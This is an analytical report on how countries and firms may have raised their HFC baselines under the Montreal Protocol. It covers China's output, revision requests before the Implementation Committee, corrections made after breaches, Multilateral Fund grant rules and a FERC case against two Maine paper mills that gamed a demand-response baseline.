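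COVID-19 would explain weak sales and low prices, but a firm with weak sales usually runs its plants less and postpones new ones. However, a chemical plant has high fixed costs, so its owner may keep it running at a loss for some time if the price still covers raw materials and power. Price wars also break out in industries with too much capacity when there is no quota to win. Wang and Wang date the steep fall in HFC prices to 2019, before the pandemic and the baseline period. Either early expansion to win quota or ordinary overbuilding could have caused that fall. Prices recovered only once, briefly, in the second half of 2021, because raw materials became more expensive.

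In 2024 China's HFC production exceeded its consumption by 689 million CO2-equivalent tonnes, more than half of what it made. Most developing countries are in group 1 and had the same baseline years as China. If importers in those countries were stocking up to raise their countries' consumption baselines, their orders for Chinese exports also raised China's production baseline, even if Chinese producers did nothing more than fill them.

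Prices after the period ended don't show whether producers were racing for quota either. By February 2024 they had risen clearly, with HFC-32 at 21,000 to 25,000 yuan a tonne. *Comment on the fluorinated refrigerant industry* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) describes a contest for market share in 2020–2022 that had since eased. Both changes would be expected after a race for quota, but the quotas took effect in 2024, and a limit on supply raises prices with or without an earlier race.

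### Whether China's total output rose

At first glance, the national totals, in millions of CO2-equivalent tonnes, surge and then collapse. The 2019 figures come from *Alternative routes to green low carbon refrigerant transformation*, a 2023 presentation by the researcher Hu Jianxin. The 2023 figure comes from the trade publication Climate Control News, and the rest come from the Ozone Secretariat.

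| | Production | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 1,600 | about 800 |
| Baseline | 1,853 | 905 |
| 2023 | – | 769 |
| 2024 | 1,261 | 572 |

The baseline row is misleading, however, because it includes the HCFC term. China's HCFC baseline for production is 29,122 tonnes, weighted by damage to the ozone layer. Suppose that half of this was HCFC-22, which has an ozone weight of 0.055 and a warming weight of 1,810:

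- HCFC-22 in the baseline = 14,561 ÷ 0.055 = about 265,000 tonnes
- its contribution to the HFC baseline = 265,000 × 1,810 × 65% = about 311 million CO2-equivalent tonnes

That leaves at most about 1,540 million tonnes for average HFC production in 2020–2022, slightly less than Hu's figure for 2019. The same calculation for consumption leaves at most about 700 million, below the figures for both 2019 and 2023. A larger share of HCFC-22 would lower both averages further.

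So unless HCFC-22 was a small part of the HCFC baseline, China's HFC output, measured by its warming effect, was probably no higher in the baseline years than just before them, and its consumption was higher in the year after they ended. Successful padding of the national baseline should have made the baseline years higher than the years around them. Hu's figures are round numbers and may not cover exactly the same uses as the official ones, so the small gap in production means little. If firms had not been competing for quota, the pandemic might also have pushed output well below its 2019 level, in which case the baseline is inflated even though output never rose.

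The choice of gas may explain part of the puzzle. Much of the competition was over HFC-32, which counts for less than half as much CO2 equivalent per tonne as HFC-134a. Factories could therefore make far more HFC-32 while barely raising the national total. China issued its first HFC quotas separately for each gas, so a firm that wanted HFC-32 quota had to make HFC-32, even if this added little to the country's baseline.

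The drop in consumption from 2023 to 2024 also has more than one possible cause. Quotas began to bind in 2024, and buyers who expected them had a reason to stockpile gas in 2023, when it would count neither towards the baseline nor against a limit. Monthly figures for each firm's output and stocks would separate these explanations. Without them, the evidence supports the claim that firms sold at a loss at least partly to win quota, but how much this added to China's baseline is uncertain. None of these accounts describes a government plan to raise the baseline.

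### Group 2, whose baseline years are ending now

The ten countries in group 2 had more than seven years' notice of their baseline period, which ends on 31 December 2026. The Ozone Secretariat's figures as of 28 August 2026 cover seven of the ten countries for 2024 and five for 2025.

| Country | HFC consumption in 2024, million CO2-equivalent tonnes | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 149.1 | not yet reported | |
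| India | 66.8 | not yet reported | |
| Saudi Arabia | 36.3 | 30.1 | −17% |
| Pakistan | 9.8 | 12.5 | +27% |
| Kuwait | 4.1 | 3.8 | −6% |
| Oman | 2.3 | 1.8 | −20% |
| Bahrain | 1.8 | 2.0 | +9% |

Iran, Iraq and Qatar have no HFC figures for either year. India produced 68.4 million tonnes in 2024, and the United Arab Emirates produced 14.0 million.

HFC consumption in the five countries with figures for both years was about 7 per cent lower in 2025 than in 2024. This is weak evidence against a race to import, because an importer that planned to pad the baseline would do best to wait until 2026, the final year. An extra tonne raises the average equally in any of the three years, but a tonne bought in 2026 costs less to store until the limits begin in 2028. Pakistan's 27 per cent rise doesn't prove padding either, because the country has 250 million people and its HFC consumption per person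 is about an eighth of China's.

The figure for the United Arab Emirates is very strange. It amounts to 13.8 tonnes per person, compared with 1.2 in Bahrain and 1.1 in Saudi Arabia, which have similar climates. When the Ozone Secretariat compiled the previous year's report, the country had reported on other substances but had not yet supplied its 2024 HFC data. If the figure is not revised, that year alone will add almost 50 million tonnes to the country's baseline, about three quarters of India's total consumption in 2024.

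The figure may be high because traders imported gas and re-exported it without anyone recording the exports, or because they stored it in warehouses. An error in units or a misplaced decimal point would also explain it, since a tenth of the figure would put the country only slightly above Bahrain per person. Nothing in the published tables favours deliberate inflation over these explanations, but somebody should check the figure before it becomes a baseline.

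The parties' figures for 2026 are due by the end of September 2027. A test like the one for China will take longer, because it needs consumption figures from after the baseline years as well as during them.

### Two paper mills and an enforcer

Nobody with legal powers has asked the firms in the refrigerant cases what they were trying to do. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which polices wholesale electricity markets, did ask this of two paper mills in Maine, Rumford Paper and Lincoln Paper and Tissue.

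From 2007 both mills took part in a programme that paid large customers in New England to draw less power from the grid. The grid operator measured the reduction against a baseline, which it first set from the customer's use over a few working days. Both mills normally generated much of their own electricity. According to FERC, each mill cut its own generation while the operator was setting the baseline and bought power from the grid instead. It then restored its generation and collected payments for the apparent reduction, although it was drawing about as much from the grid as usual.

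The programme's rules kept the false baseline in place because the rolling average excluded any day on which the operator accepted a customer's offer to cut demand. A mill whose offers the operator accepted day after day therefore never had an ordinary day counted, and its baseline stayed at the level set in the first few days.

Rumford settled in 2013 without admitting or denying a violation, agreeing to pay a $10 million penalty and give up about $2.8 million in payments. Lincoln fought the case, arguing that it had followed the programme's rules, which did not specify how much a customer should run its own generators during the baseline days. FERC rejected this argument and found that Lincoln had committed fraud, which under FERC's rules requires intent or recklessness. It ordered the mill to pay a $5 million penalty and return about $379,000. When Lincoln did not pay, FERC took it to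 federal court. The mill then went bankrupt, and the two sides settled in 2016 without a trial on the question of intent.

FERC had advantages that the Montreal Protocol's committees lack. Its investigators could demand internal documents, question employees, and compare the generators' output on the baseline days with their output in the weeks before and after. It could also rely on a general ban on market manipulation, so it did not need to show that the meter readings were false. The Montreal Protocol requires accurate data, but it does not forbid a party from importing more than it needs in a baseline year.

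## Revising the reported figures afterwards

Once its baseline years are over, a party can't raise its baseline by importing more, but it can still ask to change the figures it reported for those years. By then it may know how far it is over its limit, so the other parties have good reason to want proof that the old figures were wrong.

### What a party has to prove

Under decision XIII/15, which the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted in 2001, a party that wants to change its baseline data applies to the Implementation Committee. The Committee works with the Secretariat and the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee to check the reasons for the change, and the yearly Meeting of the Parties makes the final decision. Decision XV/19, from 2003, requires the party to name the years whose figures it wants to change, justify the new figures with documents, and describe how it collected and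 checked the data.

A party can support a request with information on its GDP, consumption trends and business activity in the sector, alongside invoices, customs papers and surveys, according to the Ozone Secretariat's report of the Committee's July 2026 meeting. A party that has lost its customs papers can send its trading partners' papers instead, and economic data can at least show whether the new figures are plausible. The Committee will also keep documents confidential if the party asks.

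Changing the figures for an ordinary year is much easier. Under an older decision, VI/5, the party sends the Secretariat a corrected number with an explanatory note.

Some parties had been labelling their data "provisional", which a tick box in the online reporting system made easy. In 2024 the Committee's president warned that a party could use this label to get round decision XIII/15. The box has since been removed, and in July 2025 the Committee decided to ignore the label, as the Ozone Secretariat reported. Three months later Mali explained that it had understood its baseline figures to be provisional, but it had never told the Secretariat.

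The Committee usually turns a request down the first time. Between July 2015 and October 2024 it considered 12 requests to change HFC baseline data and backed two. In the other ten, the party could not prove that the gas had entered its market. But a refusal is rarely final. Nine parties that had failed to convince the Committee in October 2024 were back on its agenda in July 2025. It then backed seven, the Cook Islands withdrew, and Armenia still lacked proof. A failed request means some paperwork and delay for the party, which keeps its old baseline in the meantime.

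### The requests of 2024–2026

From July 2025 to July 2026 the Committee had before it requests from 17 parties to revise their HFC figures, including the nine from 2024. The table shows how much each HFC revision would change the baseline, calculated as a third of the total change over the three baseline years. The percentages are not all comparable, because some refer to the whole baseline, some to the three-year HFC average and some to a single year.

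| Party | Change in baseline, CO2-equivalent tonnes | In per cent | Main evidence | Position after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | +9,798,600 | HFC average +104 | Invoices for the whole revision | Committee backed it |
| Mali | +1,094,000 | Baseline +273.5 | Signed declarations from importers | Evidence insufficient |
| Morocco | +889,200 | Baseline +42 | Invoices for imports and exports | Committee backed it |
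| Guinea | +436,600 | HFC average +33 | Some invoices, importers' reports | Committee backed it, with a cut in older HCFC figures |
| Armenia | +266,200 | Baseline +56 | A survey, invoices from one importer | Awaiting independent verification |
| Somalia | +200,300 | 2022 figure +172 | A report of its own data check | Evidence insufficient |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | +20,600 | 2022 figure +5 | Packing lists, customs report | Committee backed it |
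| Six Pacific islands | +10,100 in total | HFC average +5 (Kiribati) to +162 (Tuvalu) | Licences, invoices and import statements, some missing | Committee backed all six |
| Cook Islands | −675 | Baseline −12 | Insufficient | Withdrawn |
| Belize | −339,100 | Baseline −67 | Invoices and import licences | Committee backed it |
| Brazil | −3,446,900 | 2022 figure −12 | Electronic licence records | Committee backed it |
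| South Africa | – | – | – | Deferred |

The six islands are Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Niue, Tuvalu and Vanuatu. One draft decision for the November 2025 Meeting of the Parties covered every revision that the Committee had backed by then. By July 2026 the Secretariat was treating the new baselines of Bosnia and Herzegovina, Guinea and Morocco as settled. Belize's revision went to the parties' meeting in Kigali in November 2026. The Committee scheduled its next session on baseline requests for 30 and 31 October, just before that meeting.

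The upward revisions the Committee backed add about 11.2 million tonnes to the parties' baselines, and Nigeria accounts for 88 per cent of that. The total is about 1.2 per cent of China's consumption baseline. These amounts are small for the climate, but they can determine whether an importer in Bamako or Yerevan has any gas to sell.

### Mali's numbers

Mali's request would change its baseline as follows, in CO2-equivalent tonnes:

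- HFC average as first reported = about 79,600
- HFC average as revised = (1,414,693 + 1,079,923 + 1,026,175) ÷ 3 = about 1,173,600
- new baseline = 399,935 − 79,600 + 1,173,600 = about 1,493,900

The HFC average would become almost 15 times larger, but the baseline would not quite quadruple, because most of the original baseline comes from the formula's HCFC term.

Even the new baseline would leave Mali over its limit, by 19 per cent in 2024 and by 5 per cent in 2025, when it reported consumption of 1,571,571 tonnes. This is weak evidence against the idea that somebody chose the figures to end the breach, since they would presumably have chosen higher ones. But the revision would still give Mali about 17.9 million tonnes of extra allowances by 2044 under the group 1 schedule, and an excess of 5 per cent is far easier to eliminate than the present 293 per cent.

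Mali says that it compiled the first figures without a survey because it lacked the money, and that its import licensing was not fully working in the baseline years. It notified the Secretariat of an HFC licensing system only in July 2024. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) later paid for a survey, which gathered data from government departments and refrigeration technicians. Mali then extrapolated the results to sectors the survey had not reached and compared them with what importers said.

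An estimate like this is uncertain even if everyone involved is honest. The revised figures also show an odd pattern, in which consumption fell by 27 per cent from 2020 to 2022 and was then 73 per cent higher in 2024.

The Committee asked for better documents by mid-September 2026. Mali says it cannot obtain invoices and customs papers because of the conflict in the country since 2012. Records from Mali's suppliers may be more useful. Exporting countries named the destination of 96 per cent of their exports by weight in 2020, 93 per cent in 2021 and nearly all in 2022, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which passes the totals on to the importing countries. If exporters recorded about 1.2 million tonnes a year going to Mali, that would strongly support the request. A much lower total would be harder to interpret, because gas can also reach Mali through its neighbours.

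### Armenia's missing imports

Armenia has asked to add 266,218 tonnes to its baseline, and the Committee has discussed the request at five meetings in a row since 2024. Armenia's figures come from a survey that estimated HFC use in each part of the market, including workshops that import equipment empty and fill it with gas.

Armenia has few other records of HFC imports, partly because it does not monitor trade with the other members of the Eurasian Economic Union, which form a single customs territory with it. Each HFC shipment within the union should still carry a permit from the destination country, but enforcement was weak. Armenia's representative estimated that 90 per cent of all purchases went through two online marketplaces based in Russia.

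By July 2025 Armenia had produced invoices from one importer, covering about 33 of the 249 tonnes (by weight) in its proposed revision for 2020. The Committee asked for more, so Armenia wrote to the two marketplaces. One reported delivering 7 tonnes to Armenia between 2020 and 2025, but it had compiled this total with AI tools and did not present it as complete. The other gave no figures. Both banned sales of the gases in September 2025.

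These numbers are hard to reconcile. If 90 per cent of the 249 tonnes came through the marketplaces, they delivered about 224 tonnes in 2020 alone, yet one of them found only 7 tonnes of sales in almost six years. The other marketplace may have made nearly all the sales, or the first may have missed most of its own. The 90 per cent may also have been a poor guess, or the survey may overstate how much gas came in.

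Committee members disagreed about what to do, according to the Ozone Secretariat's report of the late 2025 meeting. Some pointed out that the documents covered only a small part of the claim. Others thought that Armenia had tried hard, that some of the data would never exist, and that the Committee should say what more it could reasonably expect.

One member questioned the survey because gas in use or in stock is not the same as consumption under the treaty. A survey of use in 2021 could include gas that arrived in 2019, before the baseline period.

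Members also worried about setting a precedent. Other countries in the same customs union, or in similar ones, presumably have the same gaps in their records. If an open border excused missing records, the countries that know least about their imports would have the most freedom to choose their baselines.

The Multilateral Fund provided a solution. In decision 96/22, its Executive Committee had encouraged countries to include their baseline years when the Fund pays for a check of their HFC consumption. Typically, an independent expert interviews customs officers, importers and the national ozone unit (the government office that administers the treaty), then writes a report. The work takes six months to a year. Armenia agreed to include its baseline years, and the Executive Committee approved the verification in 2026. The results should arrive in 2027, and Armenia can then keep or change its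 request.

Verification is clearly better than a survey that the interested party presents by itself, but it may not settle this case, because customs officers can tell an expert little about gas that never passed through customs. The importers' accounts and the marketplaces' sales records are more promising, but a Russian company presumably has no duty to show its records to a consultant working for the Fund.

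As of August 2026, Armenia was also the only party that had not reported its 2024 consumption, so nobody could say whether it was over its present limit.

### When incomplete papers were enough

The Committee was more lenient with Tuvalu and Vanuatu. Tuvalu's survey had found four importers bringing in gas without a licence. According to the Secretariat's report of the July 2025 meeting, none of Tuvalu's importers could produce invoices, and one had gone out of business. Committee members, however, later spoke of only one missing invoice. Vanuatu had licences, invoices and import statements from only some importers. It explained that an earthquake in 2024 had destroyed some companies' records and that it was in a legal dispute with another company.

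The Committee asked each country for a letter, received both letters the same day and backed both requests. The letters said that the figures came from companies' answers to a survey that had not asked for invoices, and that the governments had confidence in the figures.

One difference between Tuvalu and Armenia is the size of the increase. Tuvalu's baseline rises by 442 CO2-equivalent tonnes, equal to about 310 kilograms of HFC-134a, while Armenia is asking for an increase 600 times as large. Decision XV/19 has no lower standard for small requests, and the members gave the islands' practical difficulties as their reason, not the small amounts. Still, a lower standard for small claims would be sensible, because a false claim does harm in proportion to its size, while a missing invoice can be just as hard to find for 300 kilograms as for 300 tonnes.

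Guinea succeeded with a larger HFC revision than Armenia's, so the size of the revision can't explain why. In July 2025 it had invoices for about 90 per cent of its proposed figure for 2020 and about half of those for 2021 and 2022. A fire at the customs office had destroyed some of the missing invoices, and the Committee wanted more evidence. A few months later Guinea submitted reports from the importing companies that listed the number, contents and weight of the cylinders they had brought in. The Secretariat added up the quantities and found that they matched Guinea's figures.

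Some members asked why Guinea should be treated differently from Armenia, and others answered that Armenia's gap was much larger. One member said it would help to see the Secretariat's analysis in future cases, which suggests that the Committee had relied on a summary.

Statements from importers are less independent than invoices from foreign suppliers, because importers may gain from a higher baseline. In Guinea, 21 importers shared the national HFC quota for 2025, so the companies that vouched for the higher baseline could expect to share the extra allowance. Those who signed the declarations from Mali may have had the same interest, and their declarations have less detail to check. In earlier cases, parties that sent such declarations had usually added invoices or survey reports.

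Guinea's case also shows why the Committee needs to look at the whole baseline. In its HFC plan for the Multilateral Fund, Guinea had agreed to correct its older HCFC figures downwards, but in March 2025 it asked only to raise its HFC figures. A Fund official did not know why the request left out the HCFC correction, and the Committee asked Guinea for it. The HFC correction alone would have raised the baseline from about 1,827,000 tonnes to about 2,264,000, but the two corrections together lowered it to 1,798,954. Guinea reported consumption of 1,836,016 tonnes for 2024, which was slightly over its limit but would have been well within it if only the HFC figures had been corrected.

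Somalia has had less success. It argues that its original figure for 2022 must be wrong because it was far lower than in earlier years, even though the country had more and more cooling equipment. This is a reasonable argument that the figure is wrong, but it does not show by how much. Somalia says it has trouble getting the import papers, partly because its intelligence service keeps the records on certain gases. The Committee has offered to treat them as confidential.

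### Honest explanations and the incentive

The reasons parties give for their revisions are believable. Until January 2022 the international customs code system had no separate codes for the various HFCs and their blends, so customs officers could not easily tell one refrigerant from another. Morocco adapted its own system for blends only in February 2023, and its original 2022 figure left blends out. Developing countries could also wait until 2021 to license HFC imports. Nigeria, Tuvalu and Vanuatu started that year, so they had no HFC licences to count for 2020.

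If poor records caused the low figures, the original reports should become more accurate as the records improve. To test this, the next table shows how much of each revised figure the party had originally reported.

| Party | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20% | 42% | 71% |
| Guinea | 46% | 86% | 98% |
| Armenia | 37% | 56% | 68% |
| Morocco | 65% | 89% | 27% |
| Mali | 6% | 5% | 10% |

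The explanation fits the first three countries well, and the missing blends account for Morocco's drop in 2022. Mali recorded almost nothing in any of the three years, which is consistent with its statement that its licensing system barely worked.

Unfortunately, a party that was padding its figures might produce the same pattern. The earliest year has the thinnest records, so it is also the year in which an exaggerated claim is hardest to disprove. The table therefore can't replace documents. Nigeria's invoices cover its whole revision, so its request is in a different class from Armenia's, even though both show the same steady rise. (Nigeria's revised imports still grew by 85 per cent in two years, which could include some stocking up for the baseline.)

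The timing of the requests looks suspicious at first. Many countries made them while preparing their HFC plans for the Multilateral Fund, which uses the recorded baseline when assessing funding. Others made them after they appeared to exceed their limits, as Morocco and Bosnia and Herzegovina did for 2024 until the revisions raised those limits.

But the timing has an innocent explanation too. Countries usually carry out a survey when preparing a plan, and most of the requests arose when officials compared a survey with the customs data, according to the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which works with several of these countries. A breach also gives officials a reason to recheck old files. Either event gives a government both grounds to doubt its figures and a reason to want them higher, so the timing is weak evidence of whether a request is honest.

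The errors can be ordinary, as they were in Bosnia and Herzegovina. One company's shipment arrived in 2022 but cleared customs late, so it went into the records for 2023. In another case, a customs officer used the wrong tariff codes. Together these mistakes had lowered the 2022 figure by less than 5 per cent.

### Why most requests go up

Of the 16 requests whose direction is known, 13 would raise the HFC figures and three would lower them. The increases total about 12.7 million tonnes and the reductions about 3.8 million, so the imbalance is a little smaller by tonnage than by number of requests. Brazil's correction accounts for most of the reductions and is larger than any upward request except Nigeria's.

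Part of the imbalance probably comes from the errors themselves, since a weak customs service misses imports more often than it invents them. Surveys add to the imbalance because they are better at finding unrecorded gas than at finding records of gas that never arrived.

The rest could come from countries choosing which errors to correct, even if nobody lies. Suppose that 100 countries have errors in their baseline data, with 50 figures too low and 50 too high. If half of the countries with low figures ask for a correction, but only a tenth of those with high figures do, the Committee receives 25 upward requests and five downward ones, so 83 per cent are upward, close to the 81 per cent in the actual cases. Even if every correction is accurate, the parties' total allowances still end up too high, because 45 of the high figures stay in the record and only 25 of the low ones do.

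Several cases in the record suggest that errors in a party's favour last longer than errors against it. The Cook Islands asked to lower its baseline by 12 per cent because it had confused HFC-134a with HFC-143a, which counts for about three times as much per tonne. The Committee found the evidence insufficient, and the Cook Islands later withdrew the request, so the higher baseline stands. Côte d'Ivoire reported that a data entry error had led it to overstate all its HFC volumes for several years. When it learned that the Committee would have to review its new provisional figures, it withdrew them to wait for the results of a survey.

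The two countries may not have wanted to keep the higher figure, but under decision XV/19 a party needs as much proof to reduce its allowance as to increase it. A government that would gain nothing from a correction has little reason to spend months looking for invoices, so its baseline stays overstated.

Brazil and Belize did complete the process. Brazil explained that several licences included in its 2022 figures had been cancelled or had expired unused. It already had the records in an electronic system, so proving this took little work. The Secretariat's report calls them export licences but probably means import licences, because removing exports that never happened would raise the consumption figure. Belize's proof took more work, and it had to send its request twice because the first version left out 2020. Its original 2021 figure was about ten times its figures for 2020 and 2022,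 which may have made the error hard to ignore.

### Yearly figures corrected after a breach

A party over its limit can raise the limit or lower the reported figure. Lowering the figure is usually easier, since decision VI/5 requires only a note. Several parties lowered their figures (in CO2-equivalent tonnes) after their first reports for 2024 showed a breach.

| Party | First report for 2024 | Corrected figure | Limit |
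|---|---|---|---|
| Eritrea | 169,266 | 169,245 | 169,249 |
| Mozambique | 1,184,182 | 652,110 | 655,255 |
| Namibia | 916,622 | 600,368 | 774,924 |
| Uganda | 94,318 | 35,728 | 39,432 |
| Zambia | 1,166,837 | 857,857, later a figure within the limit | 699,513 |

Eritrea's correction of 21 CO2-equivalent tonnes equals about 15 kilograms of HFC-134a, roughly one small cylinder. Mozambique removed 45 per cent of its reported consumption and ended up half a per cent below its limit. Both results are close enough to the limit to look convenient, but two cases are too few to show a pattern, and Namibia ended up far below its limit.

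In October 2025 Zambia blamed a typing error and sent a lower figure, but this was still above its limit, and the parties declared it in breach. In March 2026 it reported that it had double-counted refrigerant mixtures, and this correction brought it within its limit. Zambia had checked the new data against records from its revenue authority and statistics agency, which is better support than a note alone. Even so, a party in breach has a reason to keep looking for errors until a correction brings it within its limit, and can then stop.

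The Secretariat's letters have a similar effect. It writes to parties whose figures exceed their limits, so a country that is within its limit only because it accidentally left out a shipment gets no such letter. Corrections by parties that were never in breach would make a useful comparison. If those corrections raised figures about as often as they lowered them, while corrections after a breach nearly always lowered them, the breach would be the most likely reason for the difference.

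Some parties in breach do not report a mistake in their figures. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines stood by its figure for 2024, which was 82 per cent over its limit, and blamed the growth of tourism and rebuilding after a volcanic eruption. Tajikistan also accepted that it had exceeded its limit and offered to draw up a plan, but had not sent one by July 2026. Cabo Verde, which reported almost three times its limit, had not replied to the Secretariat's letters by then.

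For the hot countries of group 2, the two procedures overlap, because changing the 2024 figure also changes the baseline and presumably has to go through the Committee. This would apply to the very high figure from the United Arab Emirates. If that figure is a mistake, the country would have to prove the error to receive a smaller allowance.

The Committee made no finding of deceit in any of these cases, whether they concerned a baseline or a single year. Deceit would be hard for it to establish, because it works mainly from the documents and explanations that parties choose to send. It can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it, and a Secretariat official told the July 2026 meeting that, as far as he knew, it had never done so.

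## Multilateral Fund grants that depend on the baseline

The Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee relies on the Ozone Secretariat's recorded baseline data to approve projects and decide how much to pay, so an error or exaggeration in a revised baseline can carry over into the grants.

According to EIA (2026), three Article 5 parties, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, do not ask the Fund for money. So a larger grant was probably not the reason the United Arab Emirates reported a very high HFC figure for 2024.

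### From tonnes to dollars

To get money for cutting HFCs, a country submits a plan with consumption limits, and the Executive Committee pays the grant in instalments. The Committee argued over the cost guidelines for these plans from 2017 until December 2024 (Multilateral Fund, 2025). The guidelines have separate rules for factories that use HFCs to make products and for workshops that repair and refill equipment.

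When a factory converts to another gas, the Fund pays the extra cost up to a ceiling for each kilogram of HFC the factory uses.

| Factory's product | Ceiling, US$ per kg | Part of it for higher running costs |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic refrigerators | 13.76 | 5.75 |
| Commercial refrigeration | 16.50 | 5.50 |
| Home air conditioners | 13.60 | 7.60 |
| Commercial air conditioners | 15.00 | 7.90 |
| Polyurethane foam | 9.00 | 5.20 |

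A country that used up to 360 tonnes of HFCs a year in servicing during its baseline years gets a fixed sum for its repair workshops. In return, it must cut consumption to at least 10 per cent below its baseline by 2029 without asking for more money. The sum depends on the country's consumption band, which is measured in tonnes of gas, not CO2 equivalents.

| Average use in servicing, tonnes a year | Grant, US$ | Gain over the band below |
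|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 135,000 | |
| 15 to 40 | 145,000 | 10,000 |
| 40 to 80 | 158,000 | 13,000 |
| 80 to 120 | 170,000 | 12,000 |
| 120 to 160 | 180,000 | 10,000 |
| 160 to 200 | 190,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 to 300 | 325,000 | 135,000 |
| 300 to 360 | 360,000 | 35,000 |

Above 360 tonnes, the Fund pays up to $5.10 per kilogram. The guidelines let a country take $360,000 instead if this rate would yield less. The rate must therefore apply to the kilograms cut, because if it applied to everything the country used, it would always yield more than $360,000. With a 10 per cent cut, it yields more than $360,000 only above about 706 tonnes.

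The Fund also limits the total reduction it will pay for in countries that have factories to convert or larger servicing sectors. It gives each of these countries a starting point in CO2-equivalent tonnes and deducts every funded cut from it. If the starting point is 2 million tonnes and the Fund pays for a cut of 300,000 under the first plan, 1.7 million tonnes remain eligible. The one exception is for factories that switch to a lower-warming HFC with the Fund's help. The Fund can pay again to remove that gas when the country needs this to meet its final limit, even if nothing remains of the starting point.

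The starting point was the last big gap in the guidelines until the Executive Committee settled it in May 2025, in decision 96/50. The Committee plans to consider the level of the starting point at the last meeting of 2029. To the extent that the starting point follows recorded consumption, an inflated baseline also raises the total that a country can claim over the decades. Low-consuming countries that use HFCs only for servicing have no starting point, because the funding bands already fix their grants.

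### Guinea-Bissau's plan

Guinea-Bissau submitted its plan in December 2025, when the Executive Committee had approved 73 such plans, according to EIA (2025). By June 2026 the committee had approved 84, which is consistent with approval of all 11 group 1 plans from the December meeting.

The size of the grant depends on tonnes of gas, so the calculation needs a conversion from CO2 equivalents. TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), by the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, gives the usual mix of HFCs in low-consuming countries. One tonne of that mix counts as about 2,100 CO2-equivalent tonnes. If Guinea-Bissau uses the same mix, and uses all of it for servicing:

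- average HFC consumption in 2020–2022 = 662,389 CO2-equivalent tonnes
- baseline = 662,389 + HCFC term of 60,002 = 722,391
- HFC use in servicing = 662,389 ÷ 2,100 = about 315 tonnes of gas
- grant for the 300–360 band = $360,000
- bonus of 20 per cent = $72,000
- total = $432,000

With a slightly different mix the country would fall below 300 tonnes, and the total would be $390,000.

The Multilateral Fund offers a bonus to low-consuming countries that promise to cut HFC consumption to 10 per cent below their average for the baseline years. This is harder than going 10 per cent below the baseline. Guinea-Bissau's limit for 2029 is 596,150 tonnes, exactly 10 per cent below its average. It consumed 568,512 tonnes in 2024, so it can earn the bonus even if its consumption rises by about 5 per cent by 2029. Nothing suggests that Guinea-Bissau inflated its average, but a country that did would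 find the bonus easier to earn, because the promised cut would start from a higher figure.

### What an extra tonne is worth

Adding tonnes to its baseline usually earns a small country nothing, because it stays in the same band. The exception is a country just short of 200 tonnes, which would gain $135,000 by crossing that threshold. The Executive Committee adopted the bands in 2023, after group 1's baseline years had ended, so a country in that group could aim for a particular band only by revising its figures, not by buying more gas.

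Above 706 tonnes, raising the average by one tonne adds 100 kilograms to a 10 per cent cut and up to $510 to the grant. Raising a three-year average by one tonne takes three tonnes of gas, which would have cost roughly $9,000 at Chinese prices for HFC-32 in early 2024. The servicing grant alone is therefore no reason to import gas to raise the baseline. It does reward reporting gas that does not exist, and it adds a little to the gain from a larger allowance.

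If Mali's request for a higher baseline were approved, its HFC average would rise from about 38 tonnes to about 560, assuming 2,100 CO2-equivalent tonnes per tonne of gas. Its servicing grant would then rise from $145,000 to as much as $360,000. The extra money would be useful to a small government office, but it probably matters less than the extra allowances, which amount to millions of CO2-equivalent tonnes.

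A firm whose HFC use is just above the Fund's limit for small users gains by reporting less, while its government may gain from a higher national total. The Fund raises its grant ceilings by 32 per cent for makers of commercial refrigeration and air conditioning that use 15 tonnes of HFCs or less, and by 40 per cent for foam makers that use 20 tonnes or less. A commercial refrigeration firm that uses 15 tonnes can get up to $326,700, while one that uses 16 tonnes can get only $264,000. The larger firm would have to use 19.8 tonnes to qualify for the same amount. To make under-reporting harder, the Fund counts all the HFCs a firm uses, not just those on the production line it wants to convert. It also refuses the higher rate to firms that make more than 40,000 units a year or have any multinational ownership.

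### Nigeria's larger cut

A higher baseline also makes the required cut larger, at least on paper, because it is set at 10 per cent of the baseline. Nigeria's baseline went up after the Executive Committee had approved the country's HFC plan. Nigeria then had to resubmit the plan and, as EIA explains, promise a larger reduction.

| CO2-equivalent tonnes | Old baseline | New baseline |
|---|---|---|
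| Baseline | 15,187,800 | 24,986,400 |
| Minimum cut by 2029 (10%) | 1,518,800 | 2,498,600 |
| Limit from 2029 | 13,669,000 | 22,487,800 |
| Fall needed from 2024 consumption | 10,356,000 | 1,537,200 |

The minimum cut grew by about 980,000 tonnes, but the reduction Nigeria actually needs from its 2024 consumption shrank by 85 per cent. The larger obligation therefore does not deter a country from asking for a higher baseline. It can even bring in more money, because the Fund pays for cuts. At the Fund's maximum rate for the servicing sector, another 980,000 tonnes would be worth about $2.4 million if the gas were R-410A, a common air-conditioning blend, or $3.5 million if it were HFC-134a.

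Nigeria chose to go further than the minimum, with a limit of 20,775,549 tonnes in 2029. UNDP, the UN's development agency, reported that the Executive Committee had approved nearly $18 million for the country, partly for its HCFC plans, and that the HFC money should help to cut more than 4.2 million tonnes. That matches the distance from the new baseline to the 2029 limit. Measured from actual consumption in 2024, the cut is 3.2 million tonnes, and compared with the 2020–2022 average the limit allows an increase of 1.5 million. (This is a point about how the Fund counts, not about Nigeria's honesty.)

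Somalia has asked to raise its baseline from 1,276,672 to 1,477,017 tonnes, but agreed to keep the same 2029 limit in its plan whether or not the request is approved. This removes much of the immediate gain from the revision, though the higher baseline would still raise Somalia's treaty allowances in later decades.

### Safeguards and their gaps

The Fund does not pay to convert HFC capacity built after a cut-off date, because firms could otherwise build factories in order to be paid to convert them. The date is 1 January 2020 for group 1 and 1 January 2024 for group 2. The parties set these dates in Kigali in 2016, so firms in group 1 still had more than three years to build factories that would qualify. The cut-off limits only the Fund's grants, so the HFCs that a newer group 1 factory used in 2021 still counted in full towards the national baseline, and therefore towards the allowance.

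The guidelines also benefit firms that moved from HCFCs to strong HFCs at their own expense before 2025. The Fund will pay for their next conversion as if it were their first. Without this rule, these firms would be worse off than those that had waited for a grant, but the rule also reduces what they lose by having chosen a gas that the treaty was about to restrict.

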